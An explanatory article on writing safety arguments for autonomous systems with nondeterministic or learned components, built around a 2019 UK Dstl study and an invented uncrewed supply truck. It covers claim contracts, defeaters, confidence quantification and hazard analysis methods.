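# Safety arguments for autonomous systems with nondeterministic components: which claims can be supported by evidence

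## Safety cases, autonomy and nondeterminism

A safety case is a written argument, together with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, oil platforms and military equipment, and regulators or customers read them before deciding whether the system may operate. "Assurance case" is a wider term that covers any critical property, such as security or availability.

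Established methods for writing safety cases suit machines whose designers can state in advance what each part will do, so they fit autonomous systems badly. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), defines autonomy as a system's use of artificial intelligence to determine its own course of action. Such a system is valuable because it can respond to situations that nobody anticipated or programmed it for, but those responses also make assurance difficult. Many autonomous systems also contain nondeterministic components, whose output nobody can determine in advance from the specification and the inputs that assessors control.

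In 2019 a consortium working for Dstl asked which types of safety argument can be made about autonomous systems with nondeterministic components. The answer depends partly on what "nondeterministic" means, since engineers use the word for several different things, and these weaken different parts of a safety argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network, describes the usual parts of an assurance case in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). These are one or more claims about the system, a body of evidence, and arguments that link the evidence and any assumptions to the claims. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence may be a test result, an analysis, a proof, a record or an expert's judgement.

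Suppose the top claim of a factory's safety argument is that a metal press will not close on an operator's hand. A light curtain, which is a row of beams 30 centimetres in front of the press, cuts the power when a hand breaks a beam. The argument divides the top claim into two smaller claims, that the curtain detects every hand that crosses it and that the press stops before the hand arrives. The factory supports the second by calculating that a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second needs about 190 milliseconds to cover the distance, and by measuring that the press never took more than 120 milliseconds to stop in 200 trials. The argument also assumes that nobody reaches round the side. An inspector who finds worn brake pads has found a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

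Two hundred trials are persuasive here because engineers understand brakes. The same mass and friction give nearly the same stopping time, so the measured stops can represent the many unmeasured ones. Nondeterminism can undermine this inference from measured to unmeasured cases.

Two notations for drawing such arguments are common. Drawing an argument makes missing steps easier to spot, though it does not strengthen weak ones. Goal Structuring Notation shows claims as "goals", the reasoning that divides them as "strategies" and the evidence as "solutions"; an SCSC working group maintains its public standard. Claims, Arguments, Evidence uses the words in its name for these three parts, and *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019) lists five building blocks for it. In the press example, splitting the top claim is decomposition, working out the 190 milliseconds is calculation,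 and attaching the trial results is evidence incorporation. Giving "close on a hand" a measurable meaning would be concretion, and relying on trials of an equivalent press would be substitution. SCSC notes that no structure or notation is universally agreed.

A good safety case also includes the search for evidence against it. In Dstl's view, developers who find none have probably not looked hard enough.

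### Kinds of nondeterminism

The table sorts six sources of variation by how they affect whether a test is repeatable and whether its result generalises, both of which matter for a safety case. A test is repeatable if assessors can run it again and get the same result. Its result generalises if it supports a claim about untested conditions.

| Source of variation | Can assessors repeat a test exactly? | What stands in the way of generalising |
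|---|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness | Yes, with the random seed recorded and everything else held fixed | Other seeds give other behaviour |
| Timing and arithmetic | Often not | One run is one sample from a spread of outcomes |
| Learned function without a specification | Yes | Nothing fixes the output for untested inputs |
| Unpredictable environment | In simulation, but not in the field | Nobody tested the scene that occurs |
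| Behaviour emerging from interaction | As far as the parts and surroundings repeat | Tests of parts do not cover the whole |
| Learning after deployment | Only on a saved copy | The system in use is no longer the one tested |

Designers add randomness when a problem has too many possible solutions to check one by one. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied a program by the lift manufacturer Orona that assigns lifts to calls with a genetic algorithm, a search that randomly mutates and recombines candidate solutions. The simulator was deterministic, but the same passengers could get different lifts on different runs. They also studied a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a model that turns images, written instructions and random noise into movements. The arm might grasp an object on one run and miss it on the next,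 even from the same starting scene.

Such randomness usually comes from a pseudo-random generator rather than a physical source. The generator is an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value, the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains what this means for language-model agents. Let *S* be the agent's current state, *P* the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and *D* the procedure that picks among them. If the generator's internal state *R* is not fixed, the output *Y* is a random draw, *Y* ~ *D*(*P*(· | *S*)). Once *R* is fixed, along with the model, its input and the numerical environment, the output is a function, *Y* = *D*(*P*(· | *S*), *R*), so a stochastic system can be exactly repeatable.

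Passing a test with one random seed is evidence only about that seed. If a scenario fails on one run in 20, a single run will miss the failure 95% of the time, and assessors need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Assessors can address this limitation with more runs, which take more testing time.

Timing produces unintended variation. The third system Valle and colleagues examined was a small wheeled rover, steered by a neural network using camera images. Image processing time changed with the computer's load, so the network received slightly different images on each run and steered differently. Message delays and the physics simulator added more variation. The effect can be large. Valle and colleagues cite measurements by Amini and colleagues on simulated driving tests, in which "soft" flakiness affected between 4% and 68% of the generated tests and "hard" flakiness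 reached 74% in some configurations.

Some of the nondeterminism comes from the simulators used to test vehicles, which are often built on video-game engines. Games don't require two runs to match. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) defines a tolerance, the acceptable variation between repeated runs. If the variation stays within this tolerance, engineers can reproduce a failed test well enough to find the fault.

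Rounding is a subtler cause of nondeterminism, and it affects large language models even when they do no sampling. Because computers round their results, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models that always chose the most probable token, using 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests handled together). One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. In one example, the most probable word was "know" on some runs and "have" on others, with a margin on one run of 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged from there. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, accuracy on that problem set no longer varied.

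An unchanged server can give different answers because it groups each request with other users' requests, and the size of this batch can alter the order of the additions, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. Rounding alone does not explain the variation, since Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor repeats the same matrix multiplication bit for bit. According to a summary of that paper on OpenAI's community forum, one prompt submitted 1,000 times produced 80 different completions, but only one after the engineers forced a single order of operations. Other users' traffic is therefore an input to a model on a shared server, and the model's assessors do not control it. On a vehicle's own computer, with a fixed batch size, the same model need not vary for that reason.

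A learned component raises a different difficulty because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. With its parameters frozen and its hardware and arithmetic fixed, an image classifier gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its tests are repeatable. It still counts as nondeterministic in the sense used here, because no specification determines the answer. According to Dstl, training data expresses the requirements only in part, because the examples show that certain pictures are cats and the algorithm generalises from them to other pictures.

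*Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that use Machine Learning* (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019) shows how much the examples leave unspecified. Four levers with three positions each have 81 combined states, and a safety case can address every one, but four greyscale pixels have about 4.3 billion. It helps that most of those states are meaningless noise. Still, no physical law assures engineers that an untested image close to a tested one will get the same answer, whereas friction gave them a comparable assurance about the press. Of the six sources of variation, this one harms repeatability the least and perhaps generalisation the most.

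The surroundings vary too. A simulator can replay a scene that a field trial can only approximate, such as a person stepping out from behind a truck. But replay doesn't test the system in scenes that nobody thought to include.

Emergent behaviour arises when parts that each meet their own requirements combine to do something that nobody required. McCloskey and colleagues warn that this behaviour may be unsafe in complex software with a great deal of authority over the system. Even if every part repeatably passes every test, it does not follow that the whole system is safe.

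A system that learns after deployment is no longer the system that was tested. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2017) observed in *Part 1* that certification assumes the system will never change, so a system that learns in use invalidates its certificate. Developers could keep a copy of the tested version and rerun the tests on it, but the results would not apply to the system in use. A milder form of the problem affects every system with learned parts, since a test result applies to one combination of algorithm, data and hardware. Dstl advises re-testing whenever any of the three changes.

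### The Dstl study

Dstl commissioned its study when machine learning was beginning to look usable in safety-related military equipment. Frazer-Nash Consultancy, an engineering firm, led the work. SeeByte (maritime), Bristol Robotics Laboratory (air) and Ricardo (general) contributed experience of autonomous systems. Montvieux and the University of the West of England covered machine learning, the University of Bristol covered verification, and the University of York covered safety.

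Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented interim results in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* at a symposium in Bristol in February 2019. They aimed to determine which types of safety argument can and cannot be made for systems with nondeterministic and emergent behaviours, and they deliberately kept to generic arguments instead of building one for a particular system. At the same symposium, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) presented *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, which reviewed arguments that developers were already making, chiefly for ground vehicles. These included conformance to a safety standard not written for autonomy, a record of past use, field testing, simulation and formal verification.

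By May, when McCloskey and colleagues spoke at a naval technology conference in Stockholm, the consortium had a general argument structure of five principles and nine templates. The structure addressed how to construct a safety argument. In their conference paper, they wrote only briefly about which claims evidence can support, but they conceded that testing cannot prove that a learned component meets a requirement for all possible inputs.

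The consortium planned to publish its output for government and industry, but no final report appears to be public. The work continued in later documents. Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues (2020) called their paper, *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims*, a logical next step and examined the evidence the structure would need. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, then wrote a 135-page set of argument templates for Dstl, including one for a safety monitor.

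To simplify the problem, the 2019 study assumed one fully autonomous platform, with its computing on board in a single embedded system, operating near people in surroundings complex enough to need artificial intelligence. It also assumed that developers trained the system before use and that it did not learn afterwards. These assumptions exclude variation from learning after deployment and from uncontrolled traffic on a shared server, but leave every other source of variation.

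McCloskey and colleagues wrote that such a system is too opaque to consider as software, too unpredictable to consider as a component and too unaware to consider as a human. Each phrase refers to an established way of arguing for safety. Engineers justify critical software by tracing every line of code to a requirement, but nobody can say with confidence what a single parameter in a deep network is for. Engineers justify a hardware component by its failure rate, and safety cases for high-integrity systems state rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, far below the error rates of good classifiers. A human operator is the natural comparison for a machine that makes complex decisions, but the machine lacks the operator's understanding of context. McCloskey and colleagues illustrated this with defaced images that a system had recognised as a 45 speed limit.

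The diagnosis explains why no single tradition carries over whole, but parts of existing practice still apply. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, argues that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, although they need new methods alongside them. Of the words in the diagnosis's three phrases, "unaware" is less apt than it was in 2019, because a robot controller such as GR00T N1.7 relates a written instruction to the scene in front of it. "Unpredictable" is more apt, because the controller samples its movements. The diagnosis is also weak in treating the system as one object. Real platforms mix learned parts with ordinary code and machinery, and a claim that cannot be supported for one part may be easy to support for another.

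### The example vehicle

An invented vehicle makes it possible to compare the arguments on equal terms. It is an uncrewed truck that carries supplies between a depot and forward positions, over tracks and open ground where soldiers move about on foot. It has no driver, and it fits the assumptions of the Dstl study. Three of its parts matter most:

- The person detector is a neural network that marks people in camera images. Its developers trained it on labelled pictures and froze its parameters before delivery.
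- The route planner samples many candidate paths at random and selects the best by a fixed score. It logs its seeds.
- The braking monitor is a short program of written rules. It applies the brakes whenever a range sensor reports an object inside the vehicle's stopping distance, whatever the planner has chosen.

Assessors can replay any of the planner's decisions from its log, check that the detector gives the same answer each time it is shown the same image, and read all of the monitor's rules. Predicting how the three components will behave together is harder. For example, if the monitor stops the truck for one soldier, the planner may plan a new path towards others who have just stepped aside to let the truck pass.

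The top claim of the vehicle's safety case is that it will cause fewer than one harmful collision, meaning one that injures a person, per 100,000 operating hours. That is a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the least demanding end of the range for high-integrity systems. A fleet of fifty such trucks, each running 2,000 hours a year, would log 100,000 hours annually, so if it only just missed the target, it would injure someone about once a year.

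## How to tell whether a claim can be supported by evidence

Four tests help to determine whether any evidence could support the truck's top claim, and they are worth applying before anyone collects evidence for it. They combine ideas from the assurance literature and do not come from any single standard or paper.

1. Some possible observation would refute the claim.
2. Assessors can gather the observations they need in a feasible time.
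3. The system and conditions that they test represent the system and conditions of deployment.
4. Assessors can support the assumptions that join the evidence to the claim, or can check those assumptions while the system is in service.

The claim that the factory press stops in time meets all four criteria. One slow stop would refute it. The trials take about a day and use the same press that is in service, and an inspector can check each morning that nobody can reach around the side.

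### Rewriting a claim as a contract

"The vehicle is safe around people" fails every test. If the truck brushes a soldier's sleeve at walking pace, assessors may disagree about whether this refutes the claim, because they have not agreed on a threshold for "safe". Without a threshold, they cannot work out how many hours of driving they need. They also cannot choose representative trials, because "around people" covers both a sentry standing in daylight and a soldier crawling through grass at dusk. The assumptions are unstated, so nobody can check them.

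A better claim takes the form of a contract. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, use this definition:

∀*i* ∈ *I*. *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

A safety claim about a model *M* can state that, for every input *i* that meets the assumptions *A*, the output *M*(*i*) meets the guarantee *G*. In one example, a neural network reads road signs for a self-driving car on motorways. The guarantee is that it misses no construction signs, and the assumptions are that the camera works and that noise and weather stay within the specification. Any realistic learned component will sometimes break its guarantee, so the developers also have to show that it does so rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable. This requires a numerical target and, because the evidence is finite, a confidence level.

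The table gives two such contracts for the truck, one for the whole vehicle and one for its braking monitor.

| Part of the contract | Whole truck | Braking monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The truck does not injure anyone by hitting them | The brakes reach full force within 0.2 seconds of the range sensor reporting an object inside the stopping distance |
| Numerical target | Fewer than one failure per 100,000 operating hours | Fewer than one failure per 1,000 demands |
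| Assumptions | The truck stays in its supply area and below 20 km/h; its software matches the tested version; people are as numerous, and behave as they did, in the trials | The range sensor reports correctly; mechanics service the brakes on schedule |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |

Readers easily confuse the target with the confidence, since both may be probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow and such forecasts have come true 95% of the time, the claim is that tomorrow will be sunny, and people should have 95% confidence in it. Engineers can trade one for the other. Evidence that gives 95% confidence in a failure rate of at most one per 100,000 hours also gives 99% confidence in a limit about one and a half times as high.

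The monitor's contract does well on the tests. A single slow response counts against it. If the monitor succeeds 2,995 times in a row, the assessors can be 95% confident that it meets the target, because a monitor that failed once per 1,000 demands would have only a 5% chance of doing so. At one trial a minute, this takes about 50 hours. The assessors can run these trials on the delivered program and brakes. The range sensor's accuracy needs separate evidence, but it is a definite property that engineers can measure.

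The contract for the whole truck is just as precise but much harder to support. An injury rate above the target would refute it, but supporting it with road trials alone would take about 300,000 hours without a harmful collision, or three years of driving by the fleet of fifty. The assumption about how people behave is also difficult to check, since soldiers who get used to the truck may start walking closer to it. The assessors still can't support the claim, but they can see from the contract which evidence they lack.

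A contract has no force in the hours when its assumptions fail, so Herd and colleagues divide the argument in two. A sufficiency claim states that the system meets its guarantee when the assumptions hold. A resilience claim covers what happens when they do not; for the sign reader, it is that the car detects the violation and switches the function off. The overall probability of meeting the guarantee is then

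P(*G*) = P(*A*) P(*G* | *A*) + P(not *A*) P(*G* | not *A*).

The same calculation works for failure rates. Suppose the truck's assumptions hold in 99% of its operating hours, and it injures someone once per 200,000 of those hours. It can still meet its overall target if it injures someone less than about once per 2,000 hours in the remaining 1%. That limit is a hundred times its normal injury rate, but it may still be difficult to show that the truck stays below it, because nobody planned for the conditions in those hours.

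Assessors also have to check that the quantity in the target corresponds to the harm. Herd and colleagues supported their sufficiency claim with a recall of 98%, meaning that the detector found 98% of the relevant objects. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, point out that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements. Suppose the truck's detector also has a recall of 98%, and each person the truck approaches appears in 30 successive pictures. If the misses are spread evenly across people, the detector misses each person in less than one picture on average, and the truck still brakes. But the detector would have the same recall if it missed one of every 50 people in all 30 pictures, perhaps because that person wears a camouflage net.

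### Claims that are false, and claims that nobody can show

A claim that fails these tests may still be true. The claim "The detector finds everyone who crosses the track in daylight" is false if the log contains even one missed soldier, and the developers must then change the detector or the claim.

One miss would refute the claim "The detector would find the person in every picture that contains one", but no amount of testing would establish it. A proof would need a mathematical definition of a picture of a person, which nobody has. Even if the claim were true of some future detector, its developers could not show that it was. They would do better to argue for a detection rate.

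On the day of delivery, the truck's top claim belongs to a third group, claims for which evidence could exist but does not exist yet. Treating such a claim as established until someone refutes it is a fallacy that weakens safety arguments, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the example of a drone operator who calls a battery healthy because it has never had a fault.

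A claim that can't be supported yet can also become impossible to support without anyone noticing. Suppose the developers retrain the detector every six months, and the fleet logs 50,000 hours in that time, a sixth of the 300,000 required to support the claim. Unless the developers can argue that hours with the old detector still count for the new one, the count restarts with each retraining and never reaches the required total.

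### Confining doubt to places where reviewers can find it

The tests so far apply to single claims, but a safety case combines many claims, and the reasoning that connects them can fail even when each claim has good evidence. A step in an argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and inductive if the premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Safety arguments have traditionally contained many inductive steps.

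Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that every step in a finished case should be deductive if at all possible. Suppose the truck's developers show that the monitor brakes for people in front of the truck, beside it and behind it, and conclude that it brakes for everyone nearby. This leaves out a soldier sheltering under the parked truck. To make the step deductive, the developers must add what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim, in this case that a person can only be in one of those three positions. Writing the claim down lets a reviewer see that it is wrong.

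Deduction does not remove the doubt about learned components, but it shows which claim is in doubt. To get from "the detector found 98% of people in the test pictures" to "it will find 98% of people in service", the developers need a side claim that the test pictures represent the pictures in service, and the doubt is about that claim. Where the developers cannot make a step deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby want them to acknowledge the gap, if necessary with a placeholder claim meaning "something missing here".

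If the reasoning is deductive, the remaining doubt lies in the evidence and the assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that evidence must do more than agree with a claim, because it may agree with the opposite claim equally well. One measure they recommend, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if *c* were false:

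[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)]

A value near zero means that the evidence is weak, and a negative value means that it counts against the claim. If the truck exactly meets its target, it has a 99.9% chance of completing a 100-hour demonstration without hurting anyone. If it is a hundred times more dangerous, the chance is still 90.5%, so a demonstration without injuries gives a measure of only 0.05. For 3,000 hours without injuries, the probabilities are 97% and 5%, and the measure rises to 0.90. Those 3,000 hours are good evidence that the truck is not a hundred times as dangerous as its target allows, but almost no evidence that it is not twice as dangerous, because the measure for that comparison is about 0.015.

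Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers into the formula. They find that asking the question informally is enough to expose bad evidence, and they give two examples from statistical testing. In the first, a test report states that a system "passed N tests", but almost any system will eventually do so if the testers ignore failures along the way. The claim has to be that the system met N demands in succession without failure and that nobody saw any other failures. In the second, engineers trust the procedure for judging each test as a pass or fail because it worked well on the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed slightly, so that record is no evidence that the procedure judges correctly against the new ones.

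### Answering defeaters

Reasons to doubt a claim can take two forms. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of the truck driving at someone. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that every soldier in the trials wore a high-visibility vest. Developers tend to look for rebutting defeaters because accidents are hard to ignore, but claims about learned components are particularly vulnerable to undercutting defeaters.

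Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to search for both kinds of objection and to answer each one, either with an analysis showing that it does not apply or by changing the system or its safety case. Some doubts will remain, and developers may deliberately accept these as residual doubts after examining them. The case is then "indefeasible", which means that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This is a demanding standard, and whether a case meets it is a judgement, because nobody can list the doubts that nobody has thought of.

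Other people are better than the developers at finding these doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This team's job is easier than the developers' because it needs only one strong defeater. Barrett and colleagues also recommend challengers from outside the developer's organisation.

A checklist of known defeaters also helps. Gohar and colleagues collected defeaters from six published safety arguments and sorted them into seven categories. Several of their drone examples apply to the truck. A model trained without the wind patterns around tall buildings is like a detector trained without smoke. Predicting an eight-minute flight from the battery used in two one-minute flights is like predicting a winter of driving from a week in June. But six arguments are a small sample, and a list of known defeaters is least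 useful for a new kind of system, so a completed checklist is weak evidence that the search for defeaters was thorough.

Even when developers find defeaters, they often record them badly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers, found that practice was largely ad hoc, and proposed 16 criteria for a good record. These include the risk that remains after a fix and the events that should reopen the question. For the truck, a card might state that the detector has never encountered snow camouflage, that the fleet may operate only below the snow line until it has, and that a change in uniform reopens the question. Operators can then check in service an assumption that nobody can prove in advance.

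### What a taxonomy of arguments sorts

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and classified the parts of safety cases for AI. Most of the team works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

A claim in the taxonomy may be that a system is safe outright, no worse than another system, safe within stated limits, or safe because it cannot do certain things. Arguments may rest on layers of safeguards, comparison with a baseline, an estimate of risk, an explanation of past failures, limits on what the system can do, or conformity with a standard. The seven families of evidence are tests, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from operation, and studies of a model's internal mechanisms. The taxonomy also matches each type of argument to a form of reasoning, such as deductive,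 statistical or analogical.

The taxonomy gives assessors a vocabulary and may help them notice a type of evidence they have overlooked. It doesn't show whether an argument succeeds, and Lee and colleagues present it as descriptive, with overlapping categories. In one of their examples, a developer argues that its system follows a safety framework, that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risks, and that the system is therefore acceptable. Lee and colleagues classify this argument as deductive, and its conclusion follows from its premises. But the second premise is harder to support than the conclusion because it covers every system that will ever follow the framework.

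Their review suggests that this weakness is widespread. Studies often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without showing that the baseline was safe or setting a threshold. Many did not state what would make their evidence good enough, and at most 10% connected claims to monitoring in operation. Even with a threshold, comparing two numbers can be misleading. In another of their examples, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25, but nothing indicates how far off the estimate might be.

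### From a measured recall to a justified one

Subjective logic offers a way to include that uncertainty. It divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. Given *r* successes and *s* failures in tests, Herd and colleagues calculate

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Before any tests, *u* is 1, and it shrinks as results come in. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution for the true success rate, which assessors can use to get an average and a 95% interval.

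*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies these formulas to a learned component that detects cones. The component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The resulting opinion is *b* = 0.9558, *d* = 0.0434 and *u* = 0.0008, so almost no uncertainty remains. The 95% interval for the true recall starts at about 94.8%, so the component would have met a target of 94%.

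However, the formulas account only for how many cones the developers tested, not for whether the labels were right or the cones resembled those on the road. The paper therefore adds uncertainty by hand, for reasons such as insufficient knowledge of the data set's quality. Suppose assessors set this extra uncertainty at 2% and scale belief and disbelief down to make room for it. The average falls only to 94.7%, which is still above the target. But the interval now starts at about 89.5%, so the assessors can no longer be confident that the component meets its target.

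This is because *u* is now about 0.021, so with a 2% doubt about the data, the 2,440 test results support the claim only as well as 94 results would have without it. Testing more cones from the same source hardly helps, because as long as the 2% doubt remains, even a million results count for no more than 98. To do better, the developers must reduce the doubt, for example by having a second team check the labels or by collecting cones from new places.

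The weak point of the calculation is the choice of 2%, which is a judgement. An assessor who chose 0.2% would get an interval starting at about 94%. The developers can't tell from the calculation which value is right, but they can see that their conclusion depends more on this judgement than on another thousand tests, which they might not have guessed from a recall of 95.66%.

### The dispute over confidence in whole arguments

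Assessors who can put a number on one claim may want to combine the numbers for all the claims into a single confidence for the safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve proposals for doing so. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. Six use theories that separate disbelief from uncertainty, as subjective logic does, and one uses weighted averages.

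Graydon and Holloway reproduced the proposers' examples where they could, then varied them to look for implausible answers. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. Averaging can produce such answers. In one proposal, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. If the proof were certainly sound and the specification certainly wrong, an equally weighted average would be in the middle of the scale, although nobody should trust the computation.

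Counterexamples do not show that a technique is usually wrong but, as Graydon and Holloway argue, its proposers bear the burden of proof. Most proposers had offered only a worked example with a plausible result, and only two of the twelve proposals included an empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. They also worried that decision-makers would trust the results too much because the techniques appear rigorous.

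Bloomfield and Rushby replied in their 2020 paper that the problem becomes simple once every step is deductive. If the claims at the bottom of an argument are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each. If they are not, adding up the doubts about each gives a safe upper limit on doubt about the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a seven-part fragment of a safety case about whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% in each part. Under the same rules, an argument with a hundred parts would need about 99.95% in each, and few experts could defend that figure for a judgement about the future.

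In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. The rules make confidence in the top claim very low for almost any large argument, and they take little account of its structure. For instance, two independent ways of showing the same thing should raise confidence, but multiplication lowers it. Their new method uses different formulas depending on whether subclaims cover separate circumstances, overlap, or support the same conclusion in diverse ways. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That answers part of the criticism, but validating the method would require showing that cases with high scores turn out to be right more often than cases with low ones.

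They also give the numbers a smaller role. Assessors should check the logic first, then look for defeaters, and only then estimate confidence, mainly to find the weak parts of an argument and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. Verbal estimates can mislead too, since planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. But before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on a numerical risk estimate over engineers' well-founded worries about seals in cold weather. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar position from experience. They found the numbers hard to justify, but producing them improved the safety case.

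The dispute affects the truck's contracts less than it might seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish probabilities that are part of a claim, such as a failure rate, from an assessor's overall belief that an argument is right, and Graydon and Holloway's criticism concerns that overall belief. The 95% in the braking monitor's contract comes from counting trials under a stated statistical model, and anyone can repeat the calculation. It accounts only for chance variation in the trials. Whether the test rig behaves like a truck with wet brakes is a separate doubt. If the assessors merged the two doubts into a single figure of, say, 90%, the engineers could not tell whether to run more trials or to test with wet brakes.

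## Arguments that all hazards and operating conditions are covered

The truck's contracts depend on lists that its developers wrote. The developers list the hazards, which are the states of the truck that can lead to harm, and write safety requirements to control them. They then collect training data and run tests in the conditions where they expect the truck to work. A safety case usually claims that the developers have identified every hazard, that the requirements deal with all of them, and that the data cover the whole operating domain, meaning the conditions the truck is meant to work in and how often each occurs.

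Every other argument depends on these claims. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody writes a requirement for it or tests for it, and a proof that the truck meets all its requirements gives no protection against it. A single missing hazard refutes the claim that the list is complete, but supporting the claim is much harder because it is partly about things nobody has thought of.

### Searching for hazards

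Functional hazard analysis is the usual starting point. Analysts list a system's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed to act, acted when it should not, or acted wrongly or late. If the truck's brakes fail to act, it may hit a soldier, and if they act without cause, a truck behind may run into it. This works well for braking because correct braking is well understood. "Avoid people" is harder to analyse because it can fail in as many ways as there are situations involving people. McDermid and colleagues conclude that, for many autonomous systems, analysts can realistically identify hazards only one scenario at a time, and then have to show that they considered enough scenarios.

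Two other traditional methods focus on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start with the failure of one part and trace its consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, consider both methods insufficient for automated driving because accidents can also come from interactions in which no part has failed. For example, the truck's monitor and planner could endanger soldiers while each works as specified.

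System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding such interactions. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which may include people, with the commands they issue and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. They then look for causes, such as a controller with an incorrect model of its surroundings. In the truck, the planner and the monitor both control movement. Asking when "start moving again" would be dangerous leads analysts to consider the seconds after an emergency stop, when soldiers may assume the truck has stopped for good and walk in front of it.

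The result is a finite list that engineers can work through. *AV-SLAF* applied STPA and a layered description of operating conditions to autonomous vehicles in a port, and identified 84 pairs, each consisting of a limitation in the vehicle's performance and a condition that triggers it. This count doesn't show how many pairs are missing. Analysts who modelled another controller or added a layer of conditions might have found more.

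A learned component's output can also be accurate and still hazardous, as *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes. A lane-keeping system may correctly measure its distance from an old lane marking that roadworkers have replaced. A drone may learn to avoid collisions by banking left, which is often a good manoeuvre, and do so when another aircraft approaches head-on and the rules of the air require both to bank right. A list of the component's possible errors would omit both hazards, so McDermid and colleagues recommend two analyses, one of errors in the system's picture of the world and one of decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect.

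### Starting from the operating domain

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, bases the scenarios that analysts examine on an explicit model of the operating domain. Developers state what the system will do without human control, list the things and conditions it may encounter, and write scenarios that combine them.

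Categories that are too coarse can hide hazards. "Wall" is too coarse for an office robot if some walls are translucent, because a laser sensor may not detect those. "People" is too coarse for a shuttle bus if children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. For the truck, the developers might need to divide "soldier" by posture, clothing and load. But each division multiplies the number of combinations, and too many make the analysis impractical.

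The analysts then take each point in a scenario where the system makes a decision, and compare what is really there with what the system believes is there. Part of such an analysis for the truck might look like this:

| Is a person on the path? | What the truck's computer registers | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A person | Keep going | Collision |
| Yes | A person | Stop | No collision, but the truck may block the track |
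| Yes | Nobody | Keep going | Collision |
| No | A person | Stop | A truck behind may run into it |
| No | Nobody | Keep going | Safe |

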